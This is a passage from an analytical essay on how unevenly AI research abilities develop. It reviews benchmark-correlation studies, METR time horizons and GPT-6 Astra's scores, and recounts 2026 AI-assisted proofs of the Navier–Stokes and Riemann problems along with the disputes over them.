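The participants were less accurate about which coding tasks would be difficult. They thought debugging would be fairly easy to automate and were unsure about making existing systems more efficient. According to Cunningham and colleagues, company reports on recent models show almost the opposite. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. One participant had anticipated the debugging failures. Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) quotes this researcher as saying that the hardest bugs produce no error message, only mathematically wrong results.

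### Fields with better checkers

That kind of bug also shows why mathematics, where a proof assistant can check the results, may be easier to automate than AI research. If an AI researcher's experiment fails, the idea may be bad or the code may contain a mistake. Another of Owen's participants described this problem with agents. Suppose an agent tries a new model design and reports that it did not work. The researcher has to decide whether to abandon the design or check the agent's code, which may take her as long as doing the experiment herself.

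Mathematicians have a similar problem when a system fails to find a proof, since the failure does not show that the conjecture is false. But they can trust a proof that the system does find. In AI research, even a success may be misleading, because a higher benchmark score can come from chance or from a flaw in the benchmark.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider it plausible that AI will advance quickly in fields where checking is easy, such as mathematics, games and much of programming, while messier fields change slowly. They expect the same unevenness within AI research. An agent can quickly measure whether a change makes a model run faster on the same chips, but testing a new model design costs far more. Some easily checked improvements can also yield only limited gains. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as efficient.

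A system could therefore improve the easily checked parts of AI research for a while, then have to wait for progress on the others. Exact checkers have limits in mathematics too, because they can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem is important. AI's recent results in mathematics test how much this limit matters.

### Full and partial automation

Erdil and Barnett's argument is about full automation, in which AI does the entire job. Owen distinguishes this from partial automation, in which AI makes a worker more productive, and deskilling, in which AI lets a less skilled person do the task. Erdil and Barnett's argument is much weaker against the claim that AI can contribute to a major discovery, because a discovery may need AI to do only one part of the job very well.

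Erdil and Barnett classify a medical scientist's search for the cause of a disease as a task that reasoning alone cannot complete. This seems right, since somebody has to examine patients or tissue. But a system might suggest the correct cause after reading thousands of papers, and laboratory staff could then test it. The scientist's job would be no closer to full automation, and most office jobs might be unaffected too. Erdil and Barnett's view allows for this, because they expect a long period in which AI is better than people at some of the tasks a job requires and worse at others.

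Partial automation helps less if the goal is to speed up a whole field because, as Barnett and Gillen argued, the work left to people limits the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this idea into a model of AI research in which tasks depend on one another and the share that only people can do shrinks as the technology improves. The model is designed to find when AI labour can replace human labour. The paper leaves the shortage of computing power for experiments to later work.

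The work left to people may also be hard to separate from the work that is automated. One of Owen's participants argued that researchers should write the code for a truly new experiment themselves, because making each decision helps them understand what went wrong later. A researcher who delegated all of her coding might finish more experiments but learn less from each. For a single discovery, she could accept that loss or go back and study the code behind the one result that looked important. She could not study the code behind every result if she were supervising hundreds of agents.

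## How closely research abilities rise together

The more closely AI's abilities rise together, the less time AI will spend ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. If its abilities all reach expert level within a few months of one another, a system that can make major discoveries in chemistry will also be close to expert level in law, accounting and AI research. Systems below expert level will then have almost no time to make major discoveries, and AI research will be automated at about the same time as other work. If some abilities reach expert level years before others, systems that are still below expert level in many areas could make major discoveries, and companies could automate AI research well before or well after other work.

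AI models that beat their rivals on mathematics benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to test models, usually beat them on programming and science benchmarks too. People who expect research abilities to arrive together can cite this correlation as evidence, and several groups have tried to measure it.

### Turning a table of scores into one number

The usual method starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Because the benchmarks use different units, researchers rescale every column to have an average of zero and the same spread. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

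Principal component analysis summarises all these correlations at once. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, for weights of a fixed total size. When scores rise together, all the weights are positive and the sum works like an overall grade. The "variance explained" is the fraction of the variation in the rescaled table that this one grade can reproduce. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, and r is not negative, the fraction is

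[1 + (K − 1) · r] / K.

If 12 benchmarks are unrelated, the first principal component accounts for one twelfth of the variance in their scores, or about 8%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.79, it accounts for 81%, and the other 19% is a mixture of chance and real differences between abilities.

### What the studies found

Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reduced language models' benchmark scores to a few numbers. These rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, which made it possible to predict how models would do on more complex tasks.

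Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same approach. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, but it assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. The predicted scores are usually close to the real ones, which supports that assumption.

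Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also from 2025, checked the assumption with a principal component analysis of newer benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. A second, much smaller component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and at operating a computer but relatively weak at understanding video and at advanced mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the lowest was OpenAI's GPT-5, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". This small effect separates mathematics from working independently over many steps, the separation Ngo and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

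Two studies found a stronger common component. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models. Among the 19 with scores on the same five well-known tests, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026 where 96 model configurations (models at particular settings, such as high or low reasoning effort) had scores on the same 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance.

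The shares are hard to compare because they depend on which tests and models a study includes. Krakauer's five tests were mostly short questions with definite answers, while Epoch AI's tests ranged from video to a factory-building game. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

Much of the correlation comes from models improving over time. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but noted that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. When Krakauer subtracted the general upward trend from each benchmark to remove this effect, the share fell from 90% to 77%. A similar correction by Zhu lowered the main factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall at all. Models released at about the same time therefore still differ in overall quality, but less consistently than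 the raw figures suggest.

Someone choosing between two current models should make this correction. A forecaster asking whether research abilities will improve over the same years should be more careful with it, because the shared rise over time is part of what they want to predict.

Krakauer also argues that models have become more specialised. On four of the tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. However, the later group contained only four models, too few for a significance test, and he could not confirm a second component in any group large enough to test. He also found that the scores had an average correlation of −0.24 after he removed the first component, which he interpreted as a trade-off between abilities. But that component was a nearly equal-weighted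 sum of five scores, so removing it leaves remainders that add up to about zero. Five such remainders with equal spread have an average correlation of −0.25 whether or not any trade-off exists, so his result is very weak evidence of specialisation.

Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customers or completing programming tasks. In his most useful test, Zhu hid one of these four at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average accounted for 77% of the differences between models. A description using three factors accounted for 81%, but this small advantage disappeared with a different prediction method. The 11 benchmarks used for each prediction included the other three work benchmarks, so this was easier than predicting office work from academic tests alone.

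### Why a high correlation does not settle the matter

All these studies measure whether models that score higher on one test also score higher on others, but not how close a model is to an expert. Suppose three models take tests in mathematics and experiment planning, and experts score 100 on both.

| Model | Mathematics | Planning experiments | Mathematics, rescaled | Planning, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
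| A | 60 | 20 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 120 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the first component explains all of the variance, even though model C is well above the experts in mathematics and far below them in planning experiments. The method loses this information because rescaling removes each test's average and spread, which makes the last two columns identical.

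If each new model gained 30 points in mathematics and 10 in planning, planning would reach 100 six models after C. Until then, the two scores would remain perfectly correlated, even though AI would be superhuman in mathematics and below expert level in planning.

A low correlation can be just as misleading. If three models scored 101, 103 and 102 in mathematics and 102, 101 and 103 in planning, the correlation would be −0.5, even though all three outperformed the experts in both.

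A large deficit in one ability can exist alongside a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, then gave ten recent models some tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on the harder version with pictures, while several models scored close to zero, even though they had a record of all their previous moves. GPT-5's score on picture versions of the test rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a written description accompanied the pictures. The models were from 2025, and the best ones matched or beat people on the text versions, so the weakness was mostly in handling images.

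### Task lengths in different fields

To compare levels, researchers need a unit that means the same thing in every field. METR uses time. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated this for nine benchmarks using the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β · log₂(t/h))),

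where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With METR's typical β of 0.6, it is 35% for a task twice as long as the horizon.

The best models of early to mid 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and competition mathematics. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If a system has a horizon of 100 minutes for software and two minutes for screen work, the formula gives it a 50% chance of completing a 100-minute software task and about a 3% chance of completing a screen task of the same length.

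The horizons were nevertheless growing at similar rates, as in the three-model example. METR estimated that screen work was about two years behind, which is consistent with a 50-fold gap taking between five and six doublings to close at roughly four months each. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly. Its horizon doubled about every 20 months, so a 50-fold improvement would take more than nine years at that rate. The delay between two abilities therefore depends on both the present gap and how fast the weaker one improves.

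METR's figures are rough. For some benchmarks it had only an overall score, so it had to assume a value for β, and some horizons were longer or shorter than any task in the benchmark. On some tests, such as answering questions about videos, longer tasks were hardly more difficult, so the measure did not apply. Inaccurate mouse clicks may also explain part of the gap in screen work. On one benchmark, the developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to such clicks.

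The models in that comparison are now far behind the best, but METR (2026) still wrote in a January note that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. METR also warned against reading its estimates too precisely. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

### The profile of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a more recent example. The table gives its scores on several kinds of task. OpenAI published the mathematics result. The lower of the two results on unfamiliar games comes from *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). The figures for computer use and command-line tasks are also OpenAI's, but they come second-hand from Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models.

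| Task | Benchmark | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% | Reported by OpenAI |
| Unfamiliar games | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Standard software, the same for every developer's model |
| Unfamiliar games | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Software that kept the model's reasoning between requests |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | Reported by OpenAI |
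| Long tasks in a command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | Reported by OpenAI |
| Scientific tasks in a command line | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 64.6% | Reported by OpenAI |

Astra scores close to the maximum on the mathematics benchmark but fails about two in five of the long command-line tasks. Its ability looks uneven, although the two percentages aren't directly comparable. A professional might also fail many of the command-line tasks, so Astra's 57.9% on them could be above expert level.

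ARC-AGI-3 compares AI systems with people on games with unexplained rules and goals. Players must work these out by trying things, which is a little like exploratory research. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. It did this by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for planning. The median person is not an expert scientist, and the games are much smaller than any scientific field, but a model that could only repeat what it had read would not do well on them.

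The two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 percentage points for the same model. The better software let Astra reuse its earlier reasoning and condense a long history instead of losing track of it. Some of the unevenness in current systems may therefore come from the software around the model, which engineers can change much faster than they can train a new model. The gap also means that a single score can badly understate or overstate an ability.

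The profile counts against the idea that all abilities are at the same level at the same time. It counts less against the idea that they rise together, because OpenAI says Astra is also the best model yet at computer use, software engineering, science and professional work.

### Why abilities rise together or separate

Abilities rise together partly because larger models trained on more data improve at most things. Differences in size can therefore explain much of the general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size. Developers keep the size of most leading models secret, so Zhu used release dates instead and found that they accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor.

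Neither result shows whether training on one subject improves performance in another. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them.

A simple model shows why it is hard to distinguish these worlds using benchmark scores. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of training effort into 80 for programming and 20 for planning experiments. Each unit raises the score in its own subject by one point and the score in the other by some fraction of a point.

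| Share of each gain that carries over | Programming | Planning experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| Half | 90 | 60 |
| Nine tenths | 98 | 92 |

Doubling the budget doubles every number in the table. A series of models with growing budgets would therefore show a perfect correlation in all three rows, including the one where training on programming does nothing for planning. The rows would differ only in their levels. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) develops this idea more generally. It proves that persistently concentrating training on some abilities produces a minimum amount of unevenness, and that favouring one ability holds others back unless shared structure makes up for it.

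Developers concentrate their training on some abilities more than others. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score each attempt quickly, which is rarely possible for research judgment or for deciding whether a surprising result is an error. If training on other tasks does little to improve those abilities, they will lag behind until someone finds a good way to train them.

Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks also suggests a contingent world, though the training may still carry over well to other subjects. Epoch AI doubts that any subject is out of reach in principle, but in a contingent world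 progress would stay broad only as long as developers kept funding it.

In a contingent world, the forecasters who expect early discoveries and those who expect AI research to be automated first could each be right. A company could train a system heavily on chemistry and get important results from it even if it remained poor at law. If AI companies spent most of their effort on AI research, they would automate that field first because of that choice. In a deep world, these choices would matter much less.

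In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, Smith suggests another reason AI's abilities might not rise together. He raises the possibility that people are already near the limit of what is possible at drawing conclusions from very little data. AI might then never greatly exceed them in judgment or intuition, even though its speed and memory are already far beyond theirs. If he is right, a system could do far more research than experts can while only matching their judgment. This would not explain a system whose judgment remained well below an expert's.

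### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmark scores can only show correlations between abilities that someone has tested. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for research ideas or direction, so the studies above provide little evidence about whether those abilities rise with the others.

Wu and colleagues' published scores from tests of scientific forecasting allow a rough calculation of how closely research abilities rise together. Across their six models, skill at picking the successful approach correlated at about 0.8 with the quality of the models' own proposals, but at only about 0.2 with skill at predicting whether an advance would happen. Six models are far too few for a firm conclusion, especially as all of them were close to chance on the prediction task. Still, one research-related ability improved a great deal from the weakest model to the strongest while another hardly changed.

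The number of separate abilities that researchers find also depends on what they test and how they count. Zhu cites one earlier study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes conflicting results partly to tests that cover too narrow a range of abilities, and points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests covering most of human intelligence.

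Benchmarks also tend to be easier than real work in the same field. METR notes that its tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. METR also cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour horizon resembles what a new employee or outside contractor could do in eight hours, rather than someone who knows the job well. This matters a great deal in research, where an expert may have spent ten years learning which measurements to distrust. A model could match a newcomer at every task on a benchmark and still lack much of what makes the expert productive.

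These problems affect score levels more than correlations. A benchmark that is too easy can still rank models correctly, but it will make them look closer to expert level than they are. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained for, to see whether the scores still follow general capability, but outsiders don't know what the training included. Unsolved research problems partly avoid this problem, because no model can have been trained on an answer that nobody had found.

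## Evidence from mathematics and theoretical physics

A problem that looks unsolved may have a solution in a paper that few people have read. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions unknown to Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Solutions to much more famous problems followed that autumn.

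### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

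The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, smooth flows last forever when there is no outside force. Under C and D, a flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof of C and D. In this proof, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer and thinner. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

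Allowing a force makes the problem easier to approach. A flow whose speed becomes infinite is easy to write down, and the equation then gives the force that would produce it. Normally that force also becomes infinite, which makes the example useless. OpenAI's agents had to find a flow in which the equation's other terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) points out that a proof of C or D qualifies for the prize but doesn't settle every case. On 20 November two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, posted a paper claiming to prove a breakdown with no outside force. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard this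 version as the real problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge also used AI throughout, but when they posted the paper, they had not released a numerical calculation that the proof depends on.

### How OpenAI's agents found the proof

OpenAI says its researchers began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They gave all the open Millennium problems to groups of agents running on an unreleased model, which the company calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they break down.

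The researchers also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a flow can break down with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. They switched the agents to a newer version of the model when one became available, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

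By this account, people chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it and arranged the exchange of ideas. The follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the mathematics came from the agents.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that they estimated a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. The software developer Simon Willison gets the same figure by applying GPT-6 Astra's public price to the 300 billion tokens, or units of text, that the agents wrote on all the problems. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of these tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at that price.

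### What the Lean check establishes

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean checks that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted mathematics, which makes an ordinary logical mistake very unlikely. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to confirm that the statement correctly expresses the real problem. The check also doesn't explain the proof, and OpenAI's paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

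Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. It added that the proof, if it survived further scrutiny, would be the most important an AI model had yet found, by a significant margin.

The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof by 10 September, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, but its rules do not allow a decision that quickly. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the conditions for a prize: an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money.

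### The dispute over the approach

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related equations for about a year. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they published a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Tao (2026) called it a remarkable achievement and said it completes an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, which the slower motion amplifies until they dominate the flow. Earlier versions needed a rougher force. Buckmaster and Alpöge made the final advance with extensive help from AI models, including OpenAI's.

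Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI concentrated on the forced version of Navier–Stokes after learning about this work. He has also asked whether OpenAI trained its model on drafts the pair had stored in Codex, and says OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he worked for a competitor. Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory" in Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. OpenAI says that nobody accessed the pair's data to solve the problem and that the proofs differ significantly, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

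The dispute bears on how much the agents achieved without human guidance. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else trying the forced version, so a suggestion to try it would have been valuable. Such a suggestion would matter less if, as OpenAI says, it gave all four statements to separate groups from the start. Even so, OpenAI's researchers learned from the rumours that such problems might be within reach. AlphaEvolve benefited from a stronger hint of this kind when Georgiev and colleagues told it what size of construction was possible.

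### The October release

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and on 6 October published 722 manuscripts from the work, organised into 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. Another contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

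The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about half the results without full verification, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports. Within a day, the company had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

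Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but mathematicians will probably find more errors as they read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

If each group of results counted as one solved problem, OpenAI's model would have solved about 9% of the 4,000 problems. The true rate could be higher or lower because some groups may cover several problems, some results are only partial, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

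*OpenProblemBench* (2026), an outside test of 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, gives a clearer success rate for GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved 14.0% on average, or 11 to 12 problems, while the full-size open models in the test solved 5.5–6.7%. The benchmark selects problems whose solutions are comparatively easy to check, so Astra might do worse on open problems in general. The 14.0% figure also depends on judges' decisions about which solutions were correct.

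### More attempts or greater ability

The October results and the Navier–Stokes proof used very different amounts of computation and human direction.

| Result | Agents | Time or computing power | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations, no outside force | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Chose it as an easier problem |
| Navier–Stokes equations, smooth force | About 10,000 | About 88 hours | Moved agents, supplied the Euler solution and pooled ideas |
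| Average result in the October release | Usually one | Equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Usually gave one prompt |

OpenAI had so many results to publish partly because it tried 4,000 problems, but that doesn't explain how one agent could solve any particular problem in a few hours. A model as weak as Tern, the imaginary system with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, would have solved about four of the 4,000 problems with one attempt at each, whereas OpenAI published hundreds of solutions. Most of the October results are therefore evidence of ability more than of persistence.

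Navier–Stokes is harder to interpret. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would be 880,000 agent-hours, compared with about 5,000 for the Euler problem. But the agents shared ideas, so they did not make 10,000 independent attempts. They also received a better model and the Euler solution along the way, and OpenAI has not reported what 100 agents could have done with the same help. The effort also left the other Millennium problems unsolved, but this was not a fair test because the researchers moved agents away from those problems.

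### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced an even more famous result on 20 November. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Their positions help determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked on it with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and he wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me".

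The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified both the proof and the statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. This resolves much of the uncertainty that a Lean check usually leaves. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

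Few people expected a proof so soon. *Understanding AI* reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a connection between separate areas. Patel had asked why language models were not finding such connections. It is still unclear whether Claude found one, because nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof. Alessandro Masullo may also have solved the problem. On the same day, he released an incomplete draft of a proof written without AI after nearly 12 years of work. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considers it credible, according to *Century-old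 maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

Yudkowsky responded by calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He had previously acknowledged that a fairly shallow system might prove it. On that view, the proof is weak evidence about AI's abilities outside mathematics. Understanding AI also says models may be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding.

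### Whether the systems were short of expert level

These systems are clearly at least at expert level in proving theorems. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that the October result on the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The systems can fall short of expert level only in other parts of a mathematician's work or outside mathematics. OpenAI has not released its model, so outsiders cannot test its general ability.

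People chose the most famous problems. It is less clear who chose the questions in the October release, because some were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them and suspect that the model did. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to do some of the work that Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem of science.

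Explanation is a more obvious weakness. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he looked at and noticed that they cited other people's work better.

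Tao worries that AI companies are producing answers without the insight that often matters more to mathematicians, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. He adds that the companies rarely disclose failed approaches, which often lead to later discoveries. More than two dozen Fields medallists warned more broadly in an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, Hindustan Times reports. A group of mathematicians advising OpenAI later asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, but OpenAI refused.

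Many of these objections concern the companies' conduct more than the models' ability. The complaint about insight does concern ability, but the results are still major discoveries, since specialists regard them as new and important. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis but explained the proof badly would still be one of the world's leading mathematicians. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a system with very uneven ability can make major discoveries in mathematics, but it gives much less support to the claim that a system mediocre at mathematics can do so.

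### Solving physics problems that experts set

Theoretical physicists also work mainly with calculations and arguments, but they rarely have a checker as exact as Lean. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) gets around this by using 50 unpublished problems with answers that the researchers can verify. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex without human hints, solved 49 at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. The researchers estimate that a world-class expert would need almost a day for each problem, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

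In several cases the researchers first marked Astra's answer wrong, then consulted experts and found that their own solution was wrong. Astra failed only one problem, which was ambiguous and which no other model solved. On average, removing web access made little difference to the models' scores, which suggests they had memorised much of the literature.

These problems test whether a model can apply known methods to a question someone else has framed. The researchers discuss why agents this good at solving problems have not led any breakthroughs in theoretical physics. Weak calculation is an unlikely explanation, given the near-perfect score. Choosing an important question and recognising when to abandon an approach are more plausible obstacles.

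In October Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, used Astra to work on a problem in particle physics. Physicists can calculate the strong nuclear force by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, but this method is hard to apply to the weak force, which acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. Craig proposed a way to extend a partial solution from 1998, and Astra led the proof after several rounds of revision with him and outside experts. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, notes in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that Craig had apparently never published on this subject. Woit had not checked the details. If the proof is correct, Craig supplied the question and the initial strategy, and Astra supplied specialist knowledge he lacked.

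### The quantum-gravity preprint

In November, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) made a more ambitious claim. When physicists treat gravity as small quantum ripples on a fixed background, their calculations produce infinities they cannot remove. The paper proposes a quantum treatment of gravity that needs no fixed background. It starts from a region of space and time bounded by the paths of light leaving one event and converging on a later one. Chandrasekaran solves Einstein's classical constraints on that boundary, then turns the remaining free quantities into quantum ones.

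He reports a finite answer for a process in which two gravitons, the hypothetical quanta of gravity, appear and disappear, whereas the usual expansion gives an infinite one. He also recovers the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, A/(4Għ), where A is the area of its horizon, along with a correction that another physicist had calculated by a different method. Agreement with known results is a useful check, but it is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be.

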